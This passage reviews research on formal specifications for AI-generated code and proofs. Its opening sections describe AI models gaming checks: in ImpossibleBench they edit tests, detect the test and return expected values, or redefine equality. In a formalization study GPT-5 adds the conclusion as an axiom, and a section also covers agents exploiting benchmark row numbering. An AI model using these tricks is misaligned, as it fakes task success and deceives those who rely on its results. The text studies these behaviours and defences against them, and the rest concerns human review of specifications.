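A model is under the most pressure to cheat when it can't pass the tests any other way. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created this situation by changing the tests for existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions, such as changing an expected result from 2 to 3. They told the models to follow the descriptions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

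GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of short programming problems altered in the same way. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value, counted how often the test had called it, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

More capable models generally cheated more in these tests, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7, so a developer's training choices may matter as much as capability. The models tested all date from 2025. SpecBench included newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, and found few deliberate exploits. However, its tasks had honest solutions, so it doesn't show whether models have become less willing to cheat when a task has no honest solution.

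Zhong and colleagues also tested several remedies:

- Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, unaltered tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance and stopped models from editing them, but not from using the other tricks.
- Telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests reduced its cheating on one set of short problems from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks, a similar change reduced it only from 66% to 54%.
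- Letting GPT-5 hand an impossible task to a person reduced the 54% to 9%. The same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

The last remedy costs some expert time, but only on tasks that a model flags. It also tells the expert which specifications need repair.

### Proofs of a fixed statement

In the cases so far, some outputs that pass are much worse than others. A proof of a fixed statement is different, because every valid proof establishes the same theorem. A stronger prover only finds a proof more often or faster. In Skalse and colleagues' terms, the proxy and the true goal coincide. It therefore didn't matter how hard Claude's agents searched for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

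This exception holds only if the kernel is sound, software blocks misleading Lean files, and the theorem is stated correctly. If the theorem is misstated, a strong prover will find the easy proof of the wrong statement, as with Erdős Problem 124. The exception also applies only when the expert wants to know that the theorem is true, not to learn from the proof.

The exception extends to software when a theorem covers everything the expert cares about in the output. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote lean-zip to make it faster, while Lean rechecked the round-trip theorem after every change. The agents could try anything that kept the theorem true. In one benchmark, the optimized version compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust version took 5.77 seconds. The optimized version also used more memory,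 which the theorem doesn't limit.

Agents can still exploit a score that the theorem doesn't cover, such as speed. The blog post *The engine knew the row numbers* (2026) discusses a database engine that AI agents wrote and formally verified. Its developers reported that it ran individual queries 22 to 61 times as fast as two leading engines. The post explains that some of the code relied on how the benchmark numbers its rows. The engine's answers are correct for any database, but the speed gained this way appears only on data numbered like the benchmark's.

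### When the model also writes the statement

The exception should not hold if the model can choose the statement as well as the proof. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested this with 303 short logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated the premises into Lean axioms and tried to prove the conclusion true or false. A model could have "proved" any answer by adding it to the axioms.

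Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the axioms, statement and proof together. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models still mostly reported failure when they couldn't find an honest proof. An AI judge reviewed 124 wrong answers and found that 77% rested on faithful translations.

The result was different when the model first wrote the axioms and statement and then had to prove the statement without changing either. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%, and more than half of the additions were simply the conclusion. It tended to do this after a first attempt had failed. A program that compared the axioms before and after caught these additions, so a simple software check can keep the statement fixed when an instruction alone is not enough.

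DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but some of its translations made the proof trivial. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated both as the same statement. Comparing the two steps couldn't detect this, because the error was already in the first step. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, couldn't connect Tokyo with the Olympics, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then reported the answer as "uncertain", so in this case it didn't use the false proof.

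The study is reassuring about how these two models behave by default, but it hardly tests a strong optimizer. Each model had only a few tries at getting its Lean code to compile, and neither was trained against the checker during the study. If one run in 100,000 hit a loophole, the about 9,000 runs in the single-step part of the experiment would have only a 9% chance of including such a run.

### Whether repairs level off

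There seems to be no direct count of how many repairs a specification needs as the systems working to it get stronger, but a simple model illustrates how the number could grow. Suppose a specification has three loopholes that more than one attempt in 10 would hit, three that between one in 10 and one in 100 would hit, and so on for each factor of ten in rarity. A search of *n* attempts will find most of the loopholes more common than one in *n*, so a thousand attempts would expose about 9 and a million about 18. Repairs would continue, but that thousandfold increase in search would only double them. If the number of loopholes is finite, repairs eventually stop.

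This model leaves out loopholes that only a more capable system can reach, such as the route to Hugging Face, and assumes that repairs don't create new ones. SpecBench offers some evidence on how well repairs work. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. More tests seem to help when an agent could already do the work but had no incentive to, but much less when it can't do the work.

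Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory gives some support to regular repair. In an extension of their model, a person can revise the goal at fixed intervals, choosing the features that matter most then. Each goal is safe only while the world stays close to its state at the last revision. If the system works twice as fast, the person has to review it twice as often, although the number of reviews for a given amount of change stays about the same. Safety also requires that the system not waste resources. Without that assumption, the person's safest choice is to switch the system off immediately.

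Better models might also need fewer repairs if they get better at working out what people want. A model that knows a database must store data doesn't need the requirement in writing. The smaller gaps of stronger models on SpecBench are consistent with this, as is the success of a general instruction to report faulty tests. One such instruction can cover many omissions, including some its author never thought of. But it works only if the model is willing to comply, so it is less reliable than a check that holds however the model behaves.

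Krentsel and colleagues argue that repairs generally can't end for software, because what people want and the software's surroundings keep changing. They make an exception for narrow, fixed requirements. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 pairs of inputs, and its specification can give the right answer for every one, so no optimizer, however strong, can find a wrong sum that satisfies it.

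## How well people review specifications

The formula for expert hours includes the time people spend reviewing a specification (*v*), but not the errors they miss. If a reviewer approves a wrong specification, the verifier applies the mistake to every output. The approach therefore depends on people judging specifications well, and few researchers have tested whether they do. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for papers claiming that people can readily interpret temporal logic, a family of languages for rules about behaviour over time. They found 25 from 2012 to 2022, none of which had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

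### Judging the rules for a robot

Siu and colleagues ran a test themselves, using signal temporal logic. In this language, *G*<sub>[0,30]</sub> before a condition means that the condition holds at every step from 0 to 30, and *F*<sub>[0,30]</sub> means that it holds at one or more of those steps. As an illustration, suppose a robot playing capture the flag starts at home and has to fetch a flag and bring it back without going near an opponent. Somebody writes these rules:

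*F*<sub>[0,30]</sub>(at the flag) and *F*<sub>[0,30]</sub>(at home) and *G*<sub>[0,30]</sub>(not near an opponent)

A robot that fetches the flag and returns home satisfies the rules. So does a robot that walks to the flag and stays there, because it was at home at step 0. The rules therefore don't guarantee a win, but a reader who stops checking after finding one winning plan will approve them.

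In the experiment, 62 people, some with training in formal methods, judged 30 cases each. They had three possible answers: the rules guarantee a win, no plan can follow the rules, or some plan follows the rules and loses. On average, 45% of their answers were right, compared with 33% for random guessing. But the rules guaranteed a win in half of the cases, so someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 50%.

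Some participants saw a given set of rules as a formula, others as indented English text or a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. Length doesn't explain the poor scores either, since each set of rules was equivalent to no more than a paragraph (MIT News, 2023).

Participants tended to approve the rules they saw, so they were right more often than not when the rules guaranteed a win but wrong more often than not when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for a single winning plan instead of considering every plan the rules allowed. The tendency to approve is a serious weakness in a reviewer, whose main job is to find specifications that allow something bad.

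Participants who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher. But the 13 most familiar with the subject were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. An organisation therefore can't use a trained reviewer's confidence to decide which specifications need a second look.

### Drawing examples before answering

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tested whether people would do better with active learning, in which they work through examples. They recruited 55 people for a similar game. Some participants had to draw three winning paths that followed the rules before saying that the rules guaranteed a win, or one losing path that followed the rules before saying that the rules allowed a loss.

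| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the rules only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Also drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Also drew paths, and software checked that they followed the rules | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because with only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time without significantly improving accuracy. But with about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points.

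One reason for the small effect is that three winning paths don't show that every path wins. A single losing path is enough to show that the rules allow a loss, but the participant has to think of it. When the rules allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn paths that followed the rules. They had understood the rules well enough to find winning paths, but had missed the losing ones. Others hadn't understood the rules. Without feedback from the software, 34% of the paths broke them.

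One participant used a better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to lose and asked whether the rules would stop it from losing. This is a sensible way to review any specification that a strong optimizer will try to satisfy.

The tendency to approve may also depend on the task. In this experiment, participants were not significantly worse at judging rules that allowed a loss.

### What carries over to experts

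In both experiments, people found it hard to judge specifications. Neither team asked anyone to review the robot's control program or a sample of its plans, so the experiments don't show that judging outputs is any easier. Reviewers who judge a specification correctly 65% of the time might do worse with the code, in which case the specification could still be the better thing to read.

Experts could also leave most of this task to a machine. Winning had an exact definition in both games, so software could check whether the rules guaranteed it. A person would then only have to confirm the definition, which fits in one sentence for Hurley and colleagues' game. The robot had to reach an objective within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. When nobody can define the goal exactly, people have to work out the consequences of the rules themselves, as in Hurley and colleagues'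 example of a robot that should watch out for nearby cyclists.

Experts who review specifications in their own field have advantages over these participants. They know the task, have seen it go wrong, and have more at stake than the $2 that Hurley and colleagues paid for each correct answer. Hurley and colleagues suggest that lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants might do better than specialists in formal methods, because they are trained to find edge cases. This is plausible but needs testing.

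Knowing the field could also mislead a reviewer. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, a specification language based on set theory. When a specification referred to real-world things, participants tended to use everyday reasoning instead of following the logic. An expert who knows what a system should do may similarly assume that a formula requires it.

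### "Until" in English and in logic

A common misreading of linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language, shows how this happens. The formula *x* U *y*, pronounced "*x* until *y*", means that *y* eventually becomes true and that *x* holds at every step before then. Many people think it also means that *x* must stop being true when *y* becomes true.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, in *Eventually, Understanding*, give two English sentences that explain the confusion. "The robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full" doesn't mean that the robot must leave as soon as the battery is full. "The robot's motor is always on until it reaches the destination" does suggest that the motor then stops. The obvious translation of the second sentence is

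*motor on* U *at destination*

but a robot that arrives and leaves its motor running forever satisfies this formula. To require the motor to stop on arrival, the author has to write

*motor on* U (*motor off* and *at destination*)

Translating the weaker formula back into English wouldn't reveal the problem, because the natural translation uses "until" and invites the same misreading. This may partly explain why English text didn't help Siu and colleagues' participants. It is also a weakness of having a model translate formal statements into ordinary language for reviewers, as Prove2Me does for mathematics.

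The misreading comes from *Little Tricky Logic*, a two-year study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022). They began it after two of them attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the language. The team tested 158 students over three years of a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and the two groups made similar errors.

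Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. They made the most errors when writing formulas, which is mildly encouraging for AI-drafted specifications, because the model writes the formulas and the expert only has to read them. But the formulas in the study were short and separate, and understanding each line of a specification is easier than working out what all the lines allow together.

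### High ratings and finished tasks

Two small studies of program specifications had more encouraging results, but neither measured how many errors people find. Ma and colleagues, whose system SpecSyn drafts specifications for C programs, asked 17 graduate students to rate 70 specifications, each paired with its code. There were five specifications for each of 14 functions, one from each of four tools and a reference version written by people. The students didn't know where each specification came from. They rated each from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them understand the program and how well it captured what the program was meant to do.

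The last column of the table shows how much of the reference specifications each tool covered with GPT-5 across Ma and colleagues' whole benchmark.

| Source | Helps understanding | Captures the purpose | Reference conditions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 1.61 | 1.62 | 16% |
| Preguss | 2.80 | 2.93 | 31% |
| SpecGen | 4.05 | 3.92 | 60% |
| SpecSyn | 3.78 | 4.07 | 76% |
| Reference | 3.99 | 3.95 | 100% |

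The students clearly recognised the weakest specifications, but they rated SpecGen's about as highly as the reference versions, even though SpecGen missed two fifths of the reference conditions across the benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because it covered only 14 functions for which every tool had produced something, and SpecGen may have done better on these than on the rest. Still, the ratings suggest that people recognise a poor specification more easily than they notice that a good one is incomplete.

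A high rating also doesn't mean that the reader would have noticed an error. To measure that, researchers have to plant errors and check whether people find them, as the Catala team did with its law students. Most of the students who felt able to certify the code had missed the planted bug.

Faria and colleagues measured how well people complete specifications with AI help. Seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny each attempted six short tasks, such as checking whether a number is prime or reversing an array. They had to add the preconditions, postconditions, loop invariants and anything else Dafny needed to verify the program. Each student did three tasks by hand and three with a tool that uses language models to generate the missing parts. One group used the tool on the tasks the other group did by hand, so differences between tasks were less likely to distort the results.

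With the tool, the students succeeded on 85.7% of tasks in an average of 6.2 minutes, compared with 42.1% in 11.1 minutes by hand. These are large gains, even for such a small study. But the researchers supplied tests that would pass only if the specification was right, so the students didn't have to judge that. The study therefore shows that AI can reduce *w*, the time it takes to write a specification, when somebody has already worked out the expected results, but it provides no evidence about *v*.

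### Reviewing a bank transfer without reading the code

*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* presents a case in which Eitan Farchi of IBM Research described a simulated online bank in English with some mathematical notation, had ChatGPT write the program, and never inspected the code line by line. The description defines the users, their accounts, who owns each account and what a transfer does to the balances. Farchi also reviewed a proof that transfers never change the total amount of money, and a version of the transfer rules in Z notation.

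When Farchi added scheduled transfers, the program grew from 106 lines to 265. The central invariant didn't change, but the full description a reviewer had to read about doubled, from roughly 280 words to 550, counting each formula as one word. The description was still incomplete, because the new version was also meant to cover recurring transfers, which the text given to the model doesn't mention. Farchi regards a recurring transfer as a series of ordinary ones, but the text would still need to specify how often to make them and when to stop.

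Farchi's review did catch a serious omission. The model's first Z version named the user making a transfer and the account to take money from, but didn't require the user to own that account, so anyone could have emptied anyone else's account. The proof couldn't have revealed this, because theft doesn't change the total amount of money in the bank.

The review missed other errors. Farchi also asked the model to design the interfaces in Z by itself, and lists among its successes a rule about ownership:

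owner(*a*) = owner(*b*) ⇒ *a* = *b*

Under this rule, two accounts with the same owner must be the same account, so nobody can have two accounts, although every user in the simulation does. The rule probably passed because it looks like it means that each account has one owner.

The specification also does not require the two accounts in a transfer to be different. If a customer transfers £10 from an account holding £100 back to the same account, the rules give that account two new balances, £90 and £110. The proof that money is conserved works only for two different accounts, but Farchi reviewed several versions of the proof and found them correct.

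This is one person's case study, and Farchi warns against treating it as a controlled experiment. But the errors are in a few lines of text that an experienced researcher published as an example of careful review. Together with the errors in half of the CLEVER benchmark's specifications, they suggest that errors can survive review even when the specification is short and the reader is competent.

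### Judging examples instead of formulas

An expert who struggles to read a formula may still know at once whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. Several tools therefore show people example behaviours and use their judgments to choose between formulas.

Suppose a language model proposes both versions of the motor rule. Software searches for a behaviour that only one version allows, and finds one in which the robot reaches its destination and leaves its motor on. It shows this behaviour to the expert, who can judge it without knowing what U means. If the expert says the behaviour is wrong, the software discards the weaker formula.

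*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explains how to find such an example. The software converts each formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads a behaviour one step at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It runs the two automata side by side and searches for a behaviour that only one accepts. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the expert doesn't have to choose. The software tries short behaviours first, so the expert usually gets a short example.

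This avoids the main difficulty in Hurley and colleagues' experiment, where participants had to think of revealing examples themselves. Here the software finds the examples, and the person only has to compare each one with what they want.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) tested PICK, a tool that works this way, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. They report a significant improvement over showing people the candidate formulas. PICK also helped people notice when none of the candidates was right, because their answers could rule out every one.

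The method requires few judgments. In *Eventually, Understanding*, people with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 13 judgments to work through nine candidate formulas, 10 for seven candidates and 8 for three. If each judgment took 30 seconds, 13 would take six and a half minutes. That is short enough for many one-off tasks, but a large specification contains many formulas. Prasad and colleagues warn that answering many questions is tiring and leads to mistakes, even when each question is simple.

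For ordinary programs, the best measured gain comes from TiCoder (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), which more than doubled the share of AI-written code that its users evaluated correctly. Other systems still need testing with people. For example, *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a tool that chooses between two specifications by asking the user what should happen when a program inserts an empty value. The paper's experiments replaced the user with a program that had the correct answers, whereas real users would sometimes answer incorrectly.

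Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choose, Don't Label* that people often make mistakes when they label individual examples. Their tool instead has the user pick one of several general descriptions of how the program might behave. This could be quicker for an expert who has a clear rule in mind, but it requires the expert to read and interpret sentences again.

All these methods need software that can find a difference between candidates. PICK works for text patterns, LTL and access-control policies because software can compute differences exactly in those languages. No program can compute them for every pair of Lean statements.

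Comparing specifications is also limited by which ones are proposed. If every proposed specification of a bank allowed transfers from an account to itself, the comparison might never produce an example of such a transfer, so the expert would have no chance to reject it.

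## Automatic checks on the specification itself

If people miss errors in specifications, software could look for them first. Software has no access to what the expert meant, so each check compares the specification with something else. The errors a check can find depend on what it uses for comparison.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triviality and counterexample search | The formal statement alone | A proof that it is empty or false, or a warning | A true, substantial statement of the wrong thing |
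| Equivalence proof | The statement and a trusted formal reference | Proofs in both directions, or no result | Mistakes in the reference |
| Probes | The specification, and the text or code it should match | Questions on which the two disagree | Anything no question covers |
| Back-translation | The statement, then its source text | Differences between two texts | Errors that the new wording hides |
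| Double formalization | The source text | Differences between two formal versions | Mistakes that both versions share |

### Statements that are trivially true or false

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five datasets for testing theorem-proving AI. One checker looks for a counterexample, meaning values that satisfy a theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion. Another tries to prove that the assumptions contradict each other, which makes the theorem trivially true. For example, one theorem assumed that a sequence had no period shorter than *N*. Lean could prove that, under the definition the theorem used, a shorter period always existed, so the theorem was trivially true.

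Other checkers look for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic, such as subtraction that stops at zero or division by zero, which gives 0 in Lean. When a checker finds a division, it tries to prove from the theorem's assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and issues a warning if it can't.

Across 10,318 problems, the checkers reported 4,833 findings, but only 398 came with a machine-checked proof of a defect. Half of those (199) were axioms in one dataset's files. A model could cite these axioms instead of proving anything. Another 79 were counterexamples. Some datasets are copies of others, so the totals count some defects more than once.

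These tools missed many of the mistakes in ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate exercises. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, reviewed the set by hand and found mistakes in 118 statements, or 32%. The checkers proved only five defects in the original dataset and one in the corrected version, and total findings fell only from 82 to 67. Most of the mistakes therefore produced no defect that a checker could prove, and most of the warnings were probably harmless.

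A statement that is too weak is especially hard to catch. One problem requires proving an inequality and finding when the two sides are equal, but its Lean version includes only the inequality. That version is true and takes some work to prove, so it passes both the counterexample and triviality checks.

Missing assumptions can also be hard to judge. In a linear algebra example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, the Lean version of a theorem omits a condition they call essential, that the space has finite dimension. But the theorem is true without it, because every subspace of any vector space has a complement, so the omission only makes the theorem more general.

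To find errors of meaning, the team also had language models compare 92 Lean statements with their sources. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its reports were right. An expert would have to read about four reports to find one real error, and more if the dataset had fewer errors.

### Proving two statements equivalent

Software can compare a new formal version of a theorem with one that an expert has already approved. Testing only whether each version implies the other accepts far too much. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements* that 1 + 1 = 2 is logically equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem. Both are true, so a prover can prove each one directly without using the other.

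*Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes BEq, a method that limits the language model writing the proofs to eleven kinds of proof command and requires each proof to mention the other statement. Poiroux and colleagues' version, BEq+, replaces the model with a fixed list of proof strategies that run on an ordinary processor.

BEq+ was tested on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 machine translations that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Of the translations BEq+ accepted, 98.0% were faithful. But it accepted only 48.3% of the faithful translations, or about 550 of 1,142.

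A better prover recognizes more of the faithful translations, but it also finds more proofs of one statement that ignore the other. When Yu and colleagues added GPT-5.6 Luna to BEq+, its false acceptances rose from 2 to 16 among 2,236 pairs labelled as different. BEq+ accepted 94% to 96% of 50 pairs of unrelated true statements.

*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the finished proof. The check allows only steps that turn one statement into the other, such as reordering its parts or rewriting an expression with an equation from Mathlib. With two of four prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol "proved" that about two in five of 104 non-equivalent pairs were equivalent. The check rejected all of these proofs, and with the best prompt it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs. A stronger prover can therefore find more equivalent pairs without lowering the standard for accepting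 them.

A translation that copies a mistake in the reference still passes, and references are often wrong, as ProofNet shows. The labels used to test these methods are also disputed. Li and colleagues changed 102 of the 471 "equivalent" labels they reviewed, partly because they compared each translation with the formal reference, whereas the original labels were based on a comparison with the English.

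Writing and reviewing a reference takes expert time too, so this approach saves time only when many translations share one reference, as they do when developers test or train a translator. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the reference easier to reuse by breaking each theorem into smaller ones called shadows. If the theorem is that *A* implies both *B* and *C*, its shadows are "*A* implies *B*" and "*A* implies *C*". A translation must imply every shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A model drafts the shadows and experts review them, which takes about ten minutes per theorem.

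The shadow test agreed with experts on 98.8% of translations, compared with 80.6% for BEq+. Accepting every translation that compiled agreed with experts only 17.8% of the time. This implies that at least 82% of the translations were wrong, so rejecting all of them would have agreed with experts more often than BEq+ did.

### Why a failed equivalence proof decides nothing

When software can't prove two statements equivalent, they may differ, or they may be equivalent but the software didn't find a proof in the time allowed. If both statements are theorems, no program can prove them logically different, because all theorems are logically equivalent.

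Suppose a translator produces 1,000 statements, 95% of them faithful, and BEq+ performs as it did on ProofNetVerif. BEq+ would reject nearly all of the 50 unfaithful statements, but also about 491 of the 950 faithful ones. An expert who assumed that every rejected statement was unfaithful would be wrong about 91% of the time. The check is still useful because it leaves about 459 fewer statements to review, but the other 541 remain unresolved.

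Yu and colleagues' tool returns "equivalent", "inequivalent" or "inconclusive". An "inequivalent" verdict does not always mean that a pair differs in meaning, because the tool uses a strict definition of equivalence that treats *a* < *b* and *a* + 1 < *b* + 1 as different. It gave that verdict to about 32% of the pairs that reviewers had judged to have the same meaning.

### Small questions with known answers

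Most new specifications have no reference. For these, Mohammad and Sheikh test the translation through its consequences:

1. A language model reads the English theorem and writes probes, which are small statements that should, or should not, follow from it.
2. Software translates the probes into Lean.
3. Lean tries to prove each probe from the translated theorem.
4. The software compares the results with the expected answers and flags the translation if too many differ.

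One of their examples is the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, a stronger form of continuity. The translation left out "closed". A probe then tested whether the translation implied that 1/*x* is uniformly continuous between 0 and 1, with the endpoints excluded. It did, but the claim is false, because 1/*x* grows without limit near 0.

In the main test, the method detected 89.6% of wrong translations and falsely flagged 3.0% of correct ones. A language model that directly judged faithfulness detected 63.3% at the same false-alarm rate. The probes did worst on errors in an object's type, such as natural numbers in place of integers, and caught 66% of them.

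These rates may overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers created the wrong translations by fixed rules, such as dropping an assumption or swapping two quantifiers, and designed the probes to catch the same kinds of error. In a separate test on 384 real translations, the method agreed with experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.77 versus 0.81).

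Probes also miss errors that none of them tests. One theorem was that a group homomorphism is injective (never sends two elements to the same place) if only the identity element maps to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are similar but needn't have inverses, and the probes found nothing wrong. The translated theorem is false, because adding the two natural numbers in a pair sends only (0, 0) to 0 but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh nevertheless treat the change as a difference of convention. A counterexample search might have caught the error, which is a good reason to use both methods.

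### Questions about a requirements document

In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) use questions to check a requirements document written in English. Their method is for companies that want to replace an old program and need a description of what it does. One model reads the code and writes questions with answers, such as "What discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000?" A second model call answers the questions from the document alone, and a third compares the two sets of answers. The document has an error if it gives 20% where the code gives 15%, and a gap if it gives no answer.

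Another model then corrects the document. After seven rounds on 15 programs from a sample credit-card system, the share of matching answers on 911 separate questions rose from 59% to 89%. In the last round, the corrections fixed 21 answers and broke 21 others.

An expert checked samples against the code and found 119 of 120 reference answers correct. The verdicts on the document were less reliable, with 93 of 120 correct before the corrections and 109 of 120 after. Five of 30 edits introduced wrong claims. The sample is small, but if one edit in six adds an error, someone has to review the edits as well as the questions.

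The questions also did little to narrow down what to read in a separate commercial system. Professional analysts had found problems in 43 of its requirements. Failed questions pointed to 33 of these, but also to 374 of the other 829 requirements. Some of those 374 may have had real problems, since the analysts' audit wasn't exhaustive, but an expert who followed the questions would still have had to read nearly half the requirements.

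Like scoring a specification against altered program results, the method treats any bug in the code as a requirement.

### Translating back into ordinary language

Back-translation, which Prove2Me uses to help reviewers who can't read Lean, can also be fully automatic. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model translates formal versions of an airline's policies back into English without seeing the original text, then compares the translation with the original.

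On Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark, automatic back-translation detected 58.9% of wrong translations at the same 3% false-alarm rate. It misses errors that disappear in ordinary language, as with "until" in temporal logic. Similarly, a Lean statement about division may read correctly in English even though Lean, unlike ordinary mathematics, gives division by zero a value.

A model can also compare the formal statement with its source directly, piece by piece. One such tool, LeanScorer, accepted 21 of 50 statements whose meaning Yu and colleagues had slightly changed, for example by requiring a group to be commutative. The unchanged pieces can outweigh the changed one in the overall score.

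The scoring formula in *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It averages the scores for a statement's assumptions, does the same for its conclusion, takes the square root of the product of the two averages, and multiplies the result by an overall score. If one of ten assumptions is missing and everything else scores 1, the final score is √0.9, or about 0.95. The system therefore also has to set minimum scores for individual parts. Its list of missing assumptions may be more useful to an expert than the score.

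### Formalizing twice

Two models can also formalize the same text separately, as in the clinical-trial study, so that an expert reads only the cases where their translations differ. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* points out that an ambiguous sentence can have two faithful translations, so a difference isn't always an error.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose two models each get 5% of specifications wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of specifications. Even if they always make the same mistake in those cases, only about 0.3% of the specifications they agree on will be wrong.

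Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other makes the same mistake 60% of the time. They will share a mistake on 3% of specifications and agree on 96% overall, so about 3.1% of the agreed ones will be wrong. Checking for agreement therefore removes less than half of the errors, despite the high agreement rate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often gave the same wrong answer to benchmark questions. This was more common among more accurate models, and it happened even between some models with no known connection. Models that learn from similar texts will probably share translation errors too, though the study didn't test translation. Using judges from different model families, as *Beyond Compilation* does, should help but can't make their errors independent.

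In *HyperLogic* (2026), which formalizes logic puzzles, two agents follow the same translation guide, so a flaw in the guide could mislead both. *HyperLogic* also searches for a situation that the formal version allows but the text forbids. Finding one proves that the formal version is missing a rule, no matter how many models agreed on the translation.

### Filtering 1,000 specifications

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 specifications, 5% of them wrong, and an expert needs half an hour to review each. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours. Instead, the organisation runs Mohammad and Sheikh's probes, and the expert reviews only those the probes flag.

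- Of the 50 wrong specifications, the probes flag 89.6%, or about 45.
- Of the 950 right ones, they flag 3.0%, or about 28.
- The expert reads about 73 specifications, 61% of them wrong, in about 37 hours.
- About five wrong specifications remain among the 927 that nobody reads.

The table compares this with the two weaker methods at the same false-alarm rate.

| Method | Flagged | Wrong among those flagged | Errors the filter misses | Expert hours |
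|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 73 | 45 (61%) | 5 | 37 |
| Model judge | 60 | 32 (53%) | 18 | 30 |
| Back-translation | 58 | 29 (51%) | 21 | 29 |

All the detection and false-alarm rates come from one benchmark of Lean theorems with mostly artificial errors, so they may not hold for other specifications. If all 50 errors were type errors, for instance, the probes would miss about 17. The result also depends on what share of the specifications are wrong. If only 1% were wrong, the probes would flag about 39 specifications, of which only nine would be wrong.

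The example also assumes that the expert recognises every error the filter flags. If the expert caught only two thirds of them, about 20 errors would remain in total. The same expert reading all 1,000 specifications would miss about 17, so the filter would save 463 hours but leave roughly three more errors. The expert might catch more than two thirds with the filter, because a failed probe shows where to look.

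The expert's hours still rise with the number of specifications, to about 370 for 10,000, but they are 93% lower than for reading everything. The expert has to spend some of the saved hours checking the filter itself. Reading a random sample of 100 unflagged specifications would take 50 hours, and the sample would have only about a 43% chance of including any of the five remaining errors.
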